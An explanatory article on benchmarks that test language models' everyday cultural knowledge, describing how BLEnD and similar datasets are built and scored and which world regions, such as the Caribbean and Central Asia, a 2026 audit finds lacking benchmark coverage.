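# Which countries culturally grounded question-answering benchmarks cover, and why data for many regions is scarce

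## What a culturally grounded question is, and when a country counts as covered

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from text on the web, which has far more about daily life in some places than in others. To measure how much a model knows about a given place, researchers build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule that lets them compare models. Benchmarks of everyday cultural knowledge have questions about topics like food, school, family and holidays. In the more careful ones, the answers come from people who grew up in the places the questions are about.

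A question is culturally grounded when its right answer depends on the customs or daily life of a named place or community. For *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked people in 16 places 500 questions, including what people most often eat in a sports stadium while watching a game. The American answer was hot dogs, the Chinese answer was popcorn and the Azerbaijani answer was chips. Each is correct for its own country, so the question has no right answer unless it names the place.

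A general-knowledge question, unlike a culturally grounded one, has the same answer everywhere. For example, the answer to "At what temperature does water boil at sea level?" is 100 degrees Celsius in both English and Azerbaijani. Many multilingual benchmarks began as translations of English questions. Yin, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *GeoMLAMA*, give two examples, XCOPA and X-CSR, whose builders translated English commonsense questions without considering what people in particular regions take for granted. Elsetohy, Hadhoud and colleagues (2026), who built the multilingual benchmark Macaron, also object that translated datasets keep their English-centred scenarios. The languages in a benchmark are therefore a poor guide to the countries it covers. A model that reads Amharic well can do well on a test translated into Amharic and still answer questions about Ethiopian birthdays poorly.

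The language of a question does not determine which country it is about. Researchers can ask about Ethiopia in English, and places with different habits can share a language, as South and North Korea do. Some benchmark builders therefore count language-culture pairs, meaning one language in one place, so Tamil in Sri Lanka and Tamil in Singapore are two pairs.

A fact about a country isn't necessarily part of its culture. Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, point out that most Portuguese people live in buildings of three to seven floors but don't therefore think of building height as part of their culture. Plenty of datasets contain such factual questions, about geography, literature or history, and models tend to score well on them because the answers are on the web. Branco and colleagues also object to questions about everyday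 life, which they think invite touristic clichés (they cite one about how Greeks celebrate New Year's Day). They prefer questions about whatever a group itself regards as its culture. That is a reasonable standard but a harder one to meet, because someone has to decide who speaks for the group.

### From a question to a score

Most builders start by recruiting annotators, who write, answer or check questions. Annotators from each place propose questions about their daily lives. The builders remove duplicates and questions that make sense in only one country, then turn the rest into templates with a blank for the place name. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) extended BLEnD to more places. To adapt a question about the most common snack for schoolchildren in the United States, they simply replaced the United States with Australia.

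Local people then answer the questions separately, without a search engine or a language model. Several people answer each question, because no one person knows what children across a country eat. Checkers merge variants such as "apple" and "apples", discard irrelevant answers such as "noodles" for a question about fruit, and count how many people gave each answer.

Benchmarks score models in two main formats. In the short-answer format, the model writes a few words, and a program compares them with the answers local people gave. In the multiple-choice format, the model picks one of several options. In BLEnD, the wrong options are answers from other places. For example, a question about the most common herb or spice in Greek cooking lists oregano alongside the answers from the United States (black pepper), China (cumin) and Mexico (epazote).

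A question template may not make sense in every country. Branco and colleagues found a BLEnD question about the main Thanksgiving dish in China, where people don't celebrate Thanksgiving. Benchmark builders can partly address this by letting annotators reject questions. Ousidhoum and colleagues gave annotators the option "does not apply to my culture", for cases like a Bulgarian facing a question about the Mid-Autumn Festival. This keeps invented answers out of the data, but it also leaves fewer usable questions for places whose customs differ a lot from those of the question writers.

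### Four meanings of "covered"

Builders like to state how many countries their benchmark covers. The numbers are hard to compare, because a country can count as covered in at least four ways:

- The country appears in some question, whoever wrote it and wherever the answer came from.
- People from the country supplied the answers.
- The country has parallel questions, that is, the same questions that the builders put to people in the other countries.
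- Anyone can download the country's questions and answers.

The number of countries a dataset describes can be far larger than the number whose residents answered questions for it. CultureAtlas, a collection of text about cultural norms, spans 193 countries, but Myung and colleagues note that its material comes mainly from English-language Wikipedia. The 193 is a count of places that somebody has described in English, and it doesn't show how many of them had residents answering questions. GeoMLAMA covers only five countries, but its answers come from people who know each one.

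Suppose a team abroad builds a benchmark that includes an imaginary country, Maravia. The team writes 40 questions about Maravia from an encyclopaedia, on topics such as the national dish and the harvest festival. It asks people in Japan what schoolchildren eat as a snack and when families have dinner, but never asks any Maravians. If a model then scores 80% on Maravia and 60% on Japan, we can't tell whether it knows Maravia better. The Maravian questions may simply be easier, and quite likely are, since models train on text like encyclopaedias.

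Now suppose that a Maravian university writes 1,000 questions, collects answers from local people and makes the data public. Maravia is much better off, but its score still can't be compared with Japan's, because nobody in Japan answered those questions. Collecting more data in Maravia alone would not change that.

Outsiders need a benchmark's files to check its answers or test a new model, but public questions can enter a model's training data and inflate its score, a problem known as contamination. Because some models may have been trained on BLEnD after its release in 2024, Ousidhoum and colleagues emphasized results on their newly collected data.

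### Countries as stand-ins for cultures

Datasets meant to cover cultures mostly count countries. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 39 papers on the subject from 2020 to 2024 and found none that explicitly defined culture. As a proxy for culture, nineteen used a geographical region, nineteen used a language, and thirteen of these used both. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2025) surveyed 127 publications and similarly found that most of the work relies on standard language or country boundaries.

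In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, a position paper on 20 benchmarks, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) think this is a mistake. They draw on anthropology, which treats culture as something people enact and argue over, shaped by history and power, rather than as a list of national traits. They describe six recurring faults in how benchmarks are built. Benchmark builders rely on Reddit, X and Wikipedia, whose users are disproportionately Western, male and urban. They treat nation states as cultures and let a few annotators represent a whole group. They also reduce moral reasoning to survey scales, assume consensus where people disagree, and leave out the context that would give questions meaning.

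AlKhamissi and colleagues criticize benchmarks that treat nation-states as cultures, arguing that borders come from politics and colonial history and cut across ethnic, linguistic and religious groups. They find this fault in six benchmarks, including BLEnD. Some of the groupings they cite are hard to defend. SeaExam, a benchmark for Southeast Asia, puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label, and LLM-GLOBE treats Arabic as a sign of "Middle Eastern culture", which overlooks Arabic speakers elsewhere. Even a single country can be too coarse a category. Liu and colleagues give the example of tofu pudding, which is typically sweet in southern China and salty in the north. If a benchmark accepts only one answer for China, a model that gives the other region's answer is marked wrong. Accepting several answers helps, provided the annotators come from both regions.

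AlKhamissi and colleagues picked their benchmarks by hand and don't claim that the sample is representative, so the six examples can't show how widespread the fault is. Their view of BLEnD is also mixed, since they praise it elsewhere for combining perspectives within and across nations.

The reasons for using countries are practical, and builders express them mostly through their recruitment rules. Collecting local answers requires finding local people and checking that they qualify. Myung and colleagues looked for native speakers who came from the place and had spent more than half their lives there, and Ousidhoum and colleagues used nearly the same rule. People can easily tell whether they meet it, and the organisers could check it against demographic details on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Such a rule is much harder to write for a culture with no agreed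 boundary. Country names are also easy to insert into templates. Liu and colleagues observe that funding or access to native speakers often limits the creation of new data, and smaller units cost more because splitting one country into ten regions requires ten groups of annotators instead of one.

This is a good argument for units that people can recognise and recruiters can check, but a weaker one for countries in particular, because the same rule works for smaller places. BLEnD has separate answers from Assam, West Java and Northern Nigeria, and the 2026 extension added the Basque Country. Builders stay at the country level mainly because smaller units cost more. AlKhamissi and colleagues accept that the nation can still be useful as one layer among many. The two sides are therefore closer than the paper's title suggests, and the remaining disagreement is about how to interpret a score.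 A model's score on "Ethiopia" is decent evidence of whether it can reproduce what a handful of Ethiopians said, but weak evidence about Ethiopian culture, let alone the several cultures inside Ethiopia.

### GeoMLAMA and the single-country sets

Early comparisons covered few countries. Yin and colleagues cite a 2020 questionnaire study that compared the United States with India on scenarios such as weddings and funerals. Their own 2022 benchmark, GeoMLAMA, covered the United States, China, India, Iran and Kenya, with prompts in English, Chinese, Hindi, Persian and Swahili.

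Annotators from the five countries first listed concepts that everyone would recognise but that differ from place to place, such as the colour of a wedding dress (usually white in American weddings, red in traditional Chinese ones). Names of festivals and presidents were excluded because rare words would have made the test harder for reasons unrelated to custom. The annotators turned 16 concepts into templates, which were sentences with one blank for the country and another for the answer. People familiar with each country filled in the answers, and the team kept those that won a majority in a survey with 33 responses across all five countries. The prompts were machine-translated into the other four languages and corrected by people, and each prompt was given four paraphrases.

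The result was 3,125 prompts, or 625 in each language. Each set of 625 consists of 125 distinct prompts, each worded five ways. If the distinct prompts are divided evenly among the countries, each country has about 25.

The models of 2022 filled in blanks or continued text, and did not reliably follow instructions, so the scoring looks unfamiliar now. For each prompt the team drew up a list of candidate answers: every correct answer from the five countries, plus some decoys. They then measured how probable the model found each candidate. Raw probability is misleading here, since a model may prefer "knives" to "chopsticks" for China merely because "knives" is the commoner word. The team corrected for this by subtraction:

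$$s_e = l_e - l'_e$$

Here $l_e$ is the average log-probability of the pieces of candidate $e$ in the full prompt ("In China, people usually eat food with ..."), and $l'_e$ is the same average with "In China" removed. The difference $s_e$ measures how much the country's name raises the candidate's average log-probability. If a prompt had two correct answers, such as rice and bread for the staple food of Iran, the team counted how many of the model's top two candidates were correct, so a model that chose noodles and rice got one out of two.

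Nearly all of the 11 models, which are now long out of date, scored between 30% and 40% on each country, somewhat better than guessing. A country's own language was often not the best one for asking about it. English, for instance, was not the best language for questions about the United States.

Other researchers built benchmarks for a single country. Myung and colleagues list CLIcK and HAE-RAE Bench for Korean, and COPAL-ID, ID-CSQA and IndoCulture for Indonesian. According to Adilazuarda and colleagues, COPAL-ID focuses on Jakarta because a general culture is difficult to define even within Indonesia. Such benchmarks can reveal a great deal about what a model knows of Korea or Indonesia, but a score of 70% on a Korean set and 55% on an Indonesian one does not show that the model knows Korea better.

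In 2024 Myung and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier work that compared models across diverse languages and cultures on the same question set. This slightly understates earlier work, because GeoMLAMA had made such a comparison for five countries, with a couple of dozen questions each.

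## The 2026 audit of 277 cultural benchmarks: which regions have questions and which have none

Researchers have published hundreds of cultural benchmarks since GeoMLAMA, and a country missing from one may well appear in another. Finding the places that all of them miss requires recording which places each one covers.

Pawar, Park and colleagues did this by hand in *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models* (2024), which reviewed more than 300 papers. Most of the research covered WEIRD countries (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), East Asia, Indonesia and India. Far less covered Africa, Central and South America, Eastern Europe and Central Asia, and the data for those regions often came from global opinion surveys or Wikipedia. The review's map shows only countries that a paper names, so it leaves out studies of the "Arab world" as a whole.

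A year later, *Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment* (Wu, Chin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 105 benchmarks, recording how their builders define a cultural group but not which groups they choose. Region and language were the most common criteria, as in earlier surveys of how researchers define culture. Almost all the datasets (97.1%) focused on the majority's view, so minorities can be missing even from a country with many questions.

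*FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) labels 277 benchmarks and a very large collection of web pages with the same regions and cultural categories. Readers can therefore check whether regions without benchmarks also lack web text for models to learn from, which neither of these counts shows. For example, they can look up social norms in Central Asia and see whether the collection has any web pages on them and whether any benchmarks cover them.

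### How the audit works

The team took 65 of the benchmarks from two earlier collections, chiefly the survey by Liu and colleagues. They found the other 212 by searching paper archives, Hugging Face and GitHub for words like "cross-cultural", "stereotype" and "dialect" combined with words like "dataset" and "benchmark". A dataset qualified if it was accessible, could be used to evaluate a model, and was documented well enough to identify its languages and regions. Adapted versions counted separately when they added something, such as a new language, so the French and Dutch versions of CrowS-Pairs, an American test for stereotypes, each have an entry.

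The 14 cultural categories come from the same survey by Liu and colleagues. Eight cover ideas and things: concepts, knowledge, norms and morals, artifacts, and four kinds of values, including social bias and hate speech. Two cover language (dialects and styles). The last four are social: relationships, context, demographics, and communicative goals (what speakers are trying to do, such as be polite). Two of the authors read each benchmark's documentation and example items and assigned it every category that seemed to fit. They copied the regions and languages from the documentation.

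The web pages come from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public collections of text for training language models, with 30.9 billion documents between them. Both are sorted only by language, so the team used each document's web address, and nothing else, to assign it to a country. If the address has an explicit country setting, the program uses that. Otherwise it consults a table of 1.3 million sites and parts of sites, which the team built from older web crawls and which links pwc.com/uk, for example, to the United Kingdom. If the table has no match, the program looks for country codes elsewhere in the address and then for a national ending such as .de or .br. It ignores endings that are widely used abroad, such as .ai, which belongs to the Caribbean island of Anguilla. The program found a country for 7.9 billion documents, about 26% of the total.

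Next, the team grouped documents by locale, meaning a language as it appears on pages linked to one country. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each of the 5,954 locales that had at least 500 usable ones, covering 297 languages. A topic model, which groups texts with similar content, found 801,344 topics in these samples. Software compared each topic with descriptions of the 14 categories, and a language model reviewed nearly all the results and changed 7% of them. Restaurant dining, a topic in American English, and travel destinations, a topic in Egyptian Arabic, both went under concepts. Less obviously, American politics went under demographics.

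Finally, the team grouped countries into regions and made a grid of regions by categories. A cell counts as covered by the web if at least 50 documents support it, and as covered by benchmarks if at least one benchmark does.

The paper doesn't name its regional scheme, but it may be M49, the United Nations' statistical standard. Names like "Middle Africa" match M49. The grid has 266 cells for 14 categories, which makes 19 regions, and M49 has 18 outside Oceania, so the number fits if Oceania counts as one. If the scheme is M49, Mexico belongs to Central America, Middle Africa runs from Chad to Angola, and Central Asia consists of five former Soviet republics, without Afghanistan.

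### The 56 empty cells

All 266 cells have enough web text, but 56 of them (21%) have no benchmark. Four regions account for 34 of the 56:

| Region | Categories with no benchmark, out of 14 | English web documents | Web documents in the region's other main languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caribbean | 11 | 66.5 million | 3.6 million |
| Central America | 10 | 18.8 million | 33.9 million |
| Central Asia | 7 | 4.7 million | 15.7 million |
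| Middle Africa | 6 | 20.5 million | 1.6 million |

A shortage of web text doesn't explain the ranking. The Caribbean has more empty cells than Central Asia, even though it has about 70 million documents and Central Asia has about 20 million.

These results partly agree with what Pawar and colleagues found two years earlier. Central America and Central Asia are on both lists of neglected places. Middle Africa is also on the new list, and the older survey listed all of Africa. The older survey also listed South America and Eastern Europe, which are not among the four regions with the most empty cells in the 2026 audit.

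Coverage also varies by subject. Context and communicative goals each lack a benchmark in 10 of the 19 regions, and the four values categories have 18 empty cells between them. Knowledge, concepts and artifacts are better covered. They are also closest to what everyday question answering tests, so if a region has only a few filled cells, those cells are probably in these three subjects.

### From regions to locales

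The same benchmarks look much sparser when the unit is smaller. Across regions, 79% of cells have at least one benchmark. Across locales, only 28% do:

| Locale-level result | Share of cells |
|---|---|
| Web text and a benchmark | 26.5% |
| Web text only | 63.9% |
| A benchmark only | 1.9% |
| Neither | 7.7% |

No region-specific benchmark covers 863 of the locales, or about 15%. This count overstates the problem, because the sample has about 20 locales per language, and many of these are just one country's language appearing on sites linked to another. Only 67 of the 863 involve a main language of the country in question. One of them is Bosnian in Bosnia and Herzegovina, even though its 3 million web documents provide ample material.

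Chichewa in Malawi is worse off, with no benchmark and too little web text in all 14 categories. It has only 546 documents, an average of 39 per category, and the threshold is 50. The program spreads documents rather evenly because it divides each topic's weight among all 14 categories, with an average of only 12% going to the best match (an even split would give 7%). A locale with fewer than 700 documents can't reach 50 in every category, whatever its pages contain. Chichewa does have very little text, but its shortfalls in the 14 categories mostly result from that one small total.

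Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, has benchmarks but hardly any web text in six categories. British English is the largest locale, with 1.33 billion documents, yet it has no benchmark in 8 of the 14 categories. This may be because benchmark builders who work in English seldom say which English-speaking country they have in mind.

The audit also provides evidence that countries sharing a language need separate treatment. Al Ghussin and colleagues compared the mix of categories in pairs of locales, using a distance that runs from 0 (the same mix) to 1. Arabic pages from Egypt and Morocco were 0.079 apart, and English pages from India and the United States were 0.071 apart. To measure the noise, the team split single locales in half at random and found that the halves were nearly always less than 0.002 apart. The differences between countries are small on the full scale but about forty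 times what chance would produce. An Arabic benchmark with questions only about Egypt is therefore a poor substitute for one about Morocco.

### How much weight the audit can bear

One benchmark can fill a cell for a whole region. The audit files BLEnD under both concepts and knowledge, so on the M49 scheme its questions about Northern Nigeria would fill both cells for West Africa, a region of 16 countries, even if nobody had written a question about Ghana or Senegal. Its questions about Mexico would likewise fill both cells for Central America, even if there were none about Guatemala or Honduras. The 21% figure is therefore a low estimate of what is missing, since a cell is empty only if the search found nothing for the entire region.

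The audit also counts all kinds of cultural benchmark, and most of them don't ask about everyday life. They include recordings of Swiss German speech, abusive comments from Wikipedia and tests for gender stereotypes in machine translation. The counts can therefore make a region's question-answering coverage look worse or better than it is. Some of the Caribbean's 11 empty categories, like communicative goals, would hardly matter to a quiz about food and holidays. A region can also have benchmarks for hate speech and dialects without a single question about what people eat. A count of question-answering benchmarks alone would be more useful here, and somebody could make one from the table of benchmarks the team has published.

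The labels are unreliable. Two annotators independently assigned 100 web topics to the 14 categories, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.25 (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They eventually agreed on a category for 85 of the topics, and the automatic labels matched theirs only 22% of the time.

Errors in the topic labels have little effect on the regional result. Al Ghussin and colleagues scrambled the labels at the observed error rate 1,000 times under each of four sets of assumptions, and every cell stayed covered in every run. In all but the most extreme runs, the smallest cell had about 260,000 documents, while the threshold was 50. The finding is therefore robust but rather uninformative, since hardly any labelling could have made a region fall below the threshold.

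The locale results are more sensitive to how topics are assigned to categories. If each topic goes entirely to one category, the share of cells with neither web text nor a benchmark rises from 7.7% to 37.6%. The share with a benchmark stays at 28% because it doesn't depend on the web labels.

The benchmark labels have a separate problem, which the scrambling test didn't touch. Because a benchmark can have several categories, the team measured agreement by the overlap between the two annotators' choices, known as the Jaccard index:

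$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the sets of categories that the two annotators chose. If one picks knowledge and concepts and the other picks knowledge and norms, they share one category out of three, and the score is 0.33. The average score was 0.43. The annotators' choices overlapped at least partly in 89% of cases, and they settled the rest by discussion, but another pair could easily have ended up with different categories. The exact figures, such as 11 for the Caribbean and 10 for Central America, could therefore shift by a few. The region labels are more reliable because they come straight from each benchmark's documentation. Relabelling would change the categories of the Caribbean's few benchmarks, but not how many benchmarks the region has.

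### The Caribbean correction

An earlier version of the audit found no questions about the Caribbean and almost no web text. Al Ghussin and colleagues explain that the web text finding was a mistake. To save effort, they had used about one-fiftieth of the English collection but all the documents in other languages, so regions whose web pages are mostly in English lost nearly all their text. With the full collection, the Caribbean's English documents rose from 1.4 million to 66.5 million, and the gap in web text disappeared.

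The explanation is surely right about the direction of the error, but it doesn't fully account for the error. Even the reduced sample had 1.4 million English documents for the Caribbean, plus 3.6 million in the region's other main languages. That averages hundreds of thousands of documents for each of the 14 categories, and the threshold is 50. The earlier version presumably counted documents more strictly in some other way.

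In the corrected numbers, languages other than English make up only 5% of the Caribbean's documents, even though most people there live in Cuba, the Dominican Republic and Haiti, where they speak Spanish or Haitian Creole. Many of the English pages probably have little to do with daily life in the region. The program doesn't analyze the text, so a hotel's booking page for foreign tourists counts as much as a local newspaper.

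The country labels aren't very reliable either. The team compared samples of them with the location of the web server and the locale the page declares. Of the labels the team was most confident in, 22% matched the server location and 41% matched the declared locale. These clues measure different things (an Egyptian recipe site may well use a server in France), so a mismatch doesn't prove a label wrong. Still, the 66.5 million English documents counted for the Caribbean are only documents whose addresses suggest a link to the region. The audit's evidence on missing benchmarks is much stronger than its evidence on available text.

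### Three long country lists

Several teams have built benchmarks that cover dozens of countries, each of which could fill many gaps at once. *CultureForest* has questions about 53 countries, *CultureLens* about 75 and *CulturALL* about 51. Their country lists show which places builders include when they aim for breadth.

*CultureForest* (2026) tests whether models can apply social norms to a situation. In one question, a young Afghan man just back from studying abroad sees his female cousin at a family party and wonders how to greet her. The correct answer is to stop at a comfortable distance and put his right hand on his chest. The language model GPT-4.1 wrote each question from three norms about the country. Three people then judged whether the options fitted those norms, with instructions not to rely on their own knowledge.

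CultureLens, which Arif, Danisman and colleagues built to study how models use cultural information (*The Culture Within*, 2026), works in a similar way. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, picked out norms for each country and wrote a scenario with two options for each norm. In one scenario, an Indonesian host has to decide what to do with a wrapped birthday present, and the correct answer is to set it aside and open it later. Three annotators rated 200 of the 9,261 records.

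Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used more varied sources for *CulturALL*. They recruited 15 volunteers to write questions from experience and reworked items from six older benchmarks, including GeoMLAMA. They also had a language model draft questions from posts they found by searching in Chinese on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network.

| | *CultureForest* | CultureLens, by Arif and colleagues | CulturALL, by Lin and colleagues |
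|---|---|---|---|
| Countries or regions | 53 | 75 | 51 |
| Items | 5,378 | 9,261 | 2,610 |
| Source of the answers | Cultural Atlas | Cultural Atlas | Volunteers, older benchmarks, social media |
| Africa | Ethiopia, Kenya, Mauritius, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Zimbabwe | The same seven, plus Egypt and South Africa | Includes Egypt, Mauritius, Morocco, Nigeria, South Africa |
| The Americas | Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, United States | The same five, plus Brazil, Canada, Peru, Venezuela | Includes Argentina, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Peru, United States, Venezuela |
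| Former Soviet Central Asia | None | None | Includes Kazakhstan |

The number of items per country also varies widely. In *CultureForest*, New Zealand has 312, compared with 380 for the five countries it covers in the Americas combined. Timor-Leste has 262, while its far larger neighbour Indonesia has 67. India, Brazil, Nigeria and the United Kingdom have none. Six countries (New Zealand, Timor-Leste, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine, Japan and Thailand) account for 29% of all items.

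### One Australian website behind two benchmarks

The source of the norms helps explain this odd distribution. Both CultureForest and CultureLens take theirs from the Cultural Atlas, a website hosted by the Australian public broadcaster SBS. All 53 countries in CultureForest are also among the 75 in CultureLens. The shorter list may result from a minimum of 50 items per country, since three countries have exactly 50 and none has fewer.

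The 75 countries appear to reflect Australia's surroundings and its migrant communities. They include Timor-Leste, Papua New Guinea, Fiji, Samoa and Tonga, as well as Malta, Mauritius, Lebanon and South Sudan, but none are in West Africa, the Caribbean or the former Soviet republics of Central Asia. This selection is sensible for a website that explains other cultures to Australians, but it is a problem in *CultureForest*, which uses the same selection and claims "broad" coverage of the world.

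The two datasets take their content, as well as their list of countries, from the website. If the Atlas is out of date about greetings in Laos, both benchmarks will mark a better-informed model wrong, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Neither procedure would catch the error, because the checkers compared the questions only with the Atlas. According to *CultureForest*, the Atlas itself draws on local communities and academic reviewers, so the answers aren't simply outsiders' guesses. Anyone can download the questions about these countries, but neither benchmark collected answers from residents or included parallel questions for every country.

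That limits what the scores can show. *CultureForest* scores its open-ended questions from −100 to 100, and GPT-5.2 scored 83 points higher on its best country than on its worst. As with the imaginary Maravia, some of that difference may come from the questions.

Arif and colleagues made one comparison that is less affected by the unrepresentative list of countries. They asked three fairly small models the same questions with and without the country's name, so each question serves as its own control. Without the name, the models' advice fitted the norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 points more often than those of the other 70. Naming the country cut the gap to between 7 and 9 points. The models evidently assume an English-speaking setting unless told otherwise.

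CulturALL doesn't depend on the Atlas, but its coverage is also thin because most of its 51 regions had no volunteer of their own. The 15 volunteers had ten nationalities between them. Six were Chinese, and four of those six wrote the Korean, Spanish, English and Japanese questions. Lin and colleagues also removed every question that all 15 of their model set-ups answered correctly. This makes the benchmark harder but distorts comparisons between countries, because the places where models do best lose the most questions.

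### The places that recur and the places that never appear

Lin and colleagues list 41 places in a table, with the main language of each. Twenty-two of them are also in both Atlas benchmarks: Argentina, Australia, Cambodia, Chile, China, Colombia, Fiji, Iraq, Japan, Lebanon, Malaysia, Mauritius, Mexico, New Zealand, the Philippines, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan, the United States and Vietnam. Nine of the 22 are in East or Southeast Asia. Only Mauritius, an island state with a little over a million people, is in Africa.

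Many much larger countries are missing from both Atlas benchmarks and from the CulturALL table. They include Tanzania, Uganda, Algeria, Ghana, Cameroon, Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has about a hundred million people. Cuba, Haiti, the Dominican Republic, Jamaica, Uzbekistan and every country between Mexico and Colombia are also missing. Norway, Finland and Switzerland are missing too, despite their wealth, but they have far more text online for other benchmark builders to use.

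The audit found no region-specific benchmark for Bosnian, but Bosnia and Herzegovina has 57 items in *CultureForest* and more in CultureLens. Those items are in English and come from an Australian website. Whether they count as coverage depends on whether one wants questions about Bosnia or questions that Bosnians have answered in their own language.

Even by the looser standard, the two Atlas benchmarks would barely change the audit's map. None of their combined 14,639 items is about a country in the Caribbean, Middle Africa or former Soviet Central Asia, and the only country they could add in Central America is Mexico. CulturALL does include Kazakhstan, and one of its 15 volunteers was Kazakh.

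## BLEnD: the same 500 questions in 16 places

CultureForest, CultureLens and CulturALL each cover 50 or more places, but their questions differ from place to place. BLEnD covers only 16, and Myung and colleagues asked people in all of them the same 500 questions. So if a model does worse on Ethiopia than on Spain, the reason can't simply be that somebody wrote harder questions about Ethiopia.

| Part of the world | Places, with the local language of each |
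|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria (Arabic), Ethiopia (Amharic), Northern Nigeria (Hausa) |
| Asia | Assam in India (Assamese), Azerbaijan (Azerbaijani), China (Chinese), Indonesia (Indonesian), Iran (Persian), North Korea (Korean), South Korea (Korean), West Java in Indonesia (Sundanese) |
| Europe | Greece (Greek), Spain (Spanish), United Kingdom (English) |
| North America | Mexico (Spanish), United States (English) |

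BLEnD covers 16 places in 13 languages because English, Spanish and Korean are each used for two places. Five of the languages (Amharic, Assamese, Azerbaijani, Hausa and Sundanese) are low-resource, meaning that little digital text or annotated data exists in them. Ousidhoum and colleagues list the language of West Java as Javanese but give it the code "su", which stands for Sundanese.

The list includes no places in South America, Oceania, the Caribbean, Middle Africa or former Soviet Central Asia. BLEnD is therefore more useful as an example of how to compare places than as a survey of the whole world.

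### One question from start to finish

One of the 500 questions is "What is a common school cafeteria food in your country?" It illustrates the choices the team had to make in building the benchmark.

Native speakers from the different places wrote the questions, on six topics: food, sport, family, education, work life, and holidays, celebrations and leisure. According to Ousidhoum and colleagues, the team told them to draw on their own background, cover a broad range of subtopics, and avoid purely factual questions and yes-or-no questions, such as whether people celebrate Chinese New Year. The team also told them to avoid stereotypes, and gave the example of a question about who usually does the house chores. The cafeteria question meets these criteria because it has many possible answers, and most people who went to school in a country can give one.

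The team then removed questions tied to a single country, often recognisable by a proper name such as Mexico's Day of the Dead. The cafeteria question contains no such name, but it assumes that schools serve food. This is a milder version of the same problem, and it is harder to notice for someone who grew up where all schools serve food.

The team replaced "your country" with the name of each place, and native speakers translated the questions. The version for South Korea uses the country's official name, the Republic of Korea, and refers to school meals rather than a cafeteria. Each question appears in both English and the local language for 14 of the places, and only in English for the United States and the United Kingdom. That makes 30 versions of each question, or 15,000 short-answer questions.

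Five people in each place then answered in their own language, and each could give up to three answers. Four of the five South Koreans mentioned kimchi and three mentioned rice. The answer key accepts three Korean words for rice: *bap*, *ssalbap* and *ssal*. It also records how many people didn't know, gave no answer or thought the question didn't apply to them, and all three counts are zero for this question.

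Merging the answers takes some judgement. Ousidhoum and colleagues describe a rule that keeps broader and narrower terms apart, so "fruit" and "mango" count as different answers. Such decisions can change which answer comes top. Suppose two people say fried rice, two say steamed rice and three say noodles. Noodles win by three votes to two if the checker keeps the two kinds of rice apart, but rice wins by four to three if the checker merges them.

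Nearly two-thirds of BLEnD's questions have concrete, visible answers, such as dishes, instruments and sports equipment. *BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used the language model GPT-4o to select the templates with such answers so that it could test models with pictures, and GPT-4o selected 320 of the 500.

### Scoring a short answer

The short-answer score for a place is the percentage of its questions on which the model's answer matches any of the local answers:

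$$\text{Score}_c = \frac{100}{|Q_c|}\sum_{q \in Q_c} m(r_q, A_{q,c})$$

Here $Q_c$ is the set of questions that the program can score for place $c$, $r_q$ is the model's response to question $q$, and $A_{q,c}$ is the list of accepted answers from people in that place. The function $m$ is 1 if the response matches an answer on the list and 0 otherwise.

Here is how that works on four invented questions about the imaginary country of Maravia:

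| Question | Local answers, with votes | Model's answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do schoolchildren eat as a snack? | bread (4), banana (2) | bananas | 1 |
| When do people have dinner? | 20:00 (3), 19:30 (2) | 19:00 | 0 |
| Which instrument do young people play? | guitar (5), drum (1) | drum | 1 |
| What do people eat on birthdays? | honey cake (3), rice pudding (2) | cake | 0 |

The model gets two out of four, or 50%. Its answer about the drum counts as much as "guitar" would have, even though only one Maravian mentioned drums and all five mentioned guitars. If each answer's score were instead its votes divided by the top answer's votes, "bananas" would earn 0.5, "drum" would earn 0.2, and the total score would fall to 17.5%. Unweighted scoring seems the better choice here, since the people who gave the less common answers may simply come from another part of the country.

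The program can match "bananas" with "banana" because it reduces words to a common form. Ousidhoum and colleagues mention tools that strip grammatical endings in languages such as Arabic, and the removal of accents in Spanish, French and Greek. They deliberately don't use software that compares the meanings of answers, because in a question about breakfast, for example, a croissant is close in meaning to cake or bread but may still be the wrong answer. This is reasonable, but a program that matches words will also reject "cake" for "honey cake" when a Maravian might have accepted it.

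The number of accepted answers also affects how hard a question is. If Maravians all eat the same thing on birthdays, the list has one entry and the model must name it. If another country's five annotators name eight different foods between them, a model that names any popular party food has a good chance of being right. The same questions can therefore be harder in one place than in another for reasons unrelated to how much the model knows.

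### Four options, all from somewhere

The multiple-choice questions are in English only, and each has four options. The correct option is the answer with the most local votes. For the cafeteria question about South Korea, the correct option is kimchi, and the wrong options might be school dishes from Greece, Mexico and Ethiopia.

Three South Koreans named rice, so a model that writes "rice" in the short-answer format is right. Rice wasn't the top South Korean answer, but it would be unfair to use it as a wrong option in the multiple-choice format, even if it were the top answer in Indonesia or China. For the later, larger version of BLEnD, Ousidhoum and colleagues had annotators check that each question had exactly one correct option and flag any question with more than one for removal.

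Taking wrong options from other places makes every option plausible somewhere. The same English question also appears for several places with different right answers, so a model can't succeed by learning a single answer to it. But a model can pick kimchi just by associating it with Korea, without any knowledge of school meals. The format is therefore a good test of whether a model can tell countries apart but a weaker test of its knowledge of one country, and it gets easier the more distinctive the local dish is.

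Random guessing scores 25% on the four-option questions and close to zero on the short-answer ones, so their percentages aren't comparable. A common correction is to subtract 25 from the multiple-choice score and divide the remainder by 75. A score of 40% then becomes 0.2, a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

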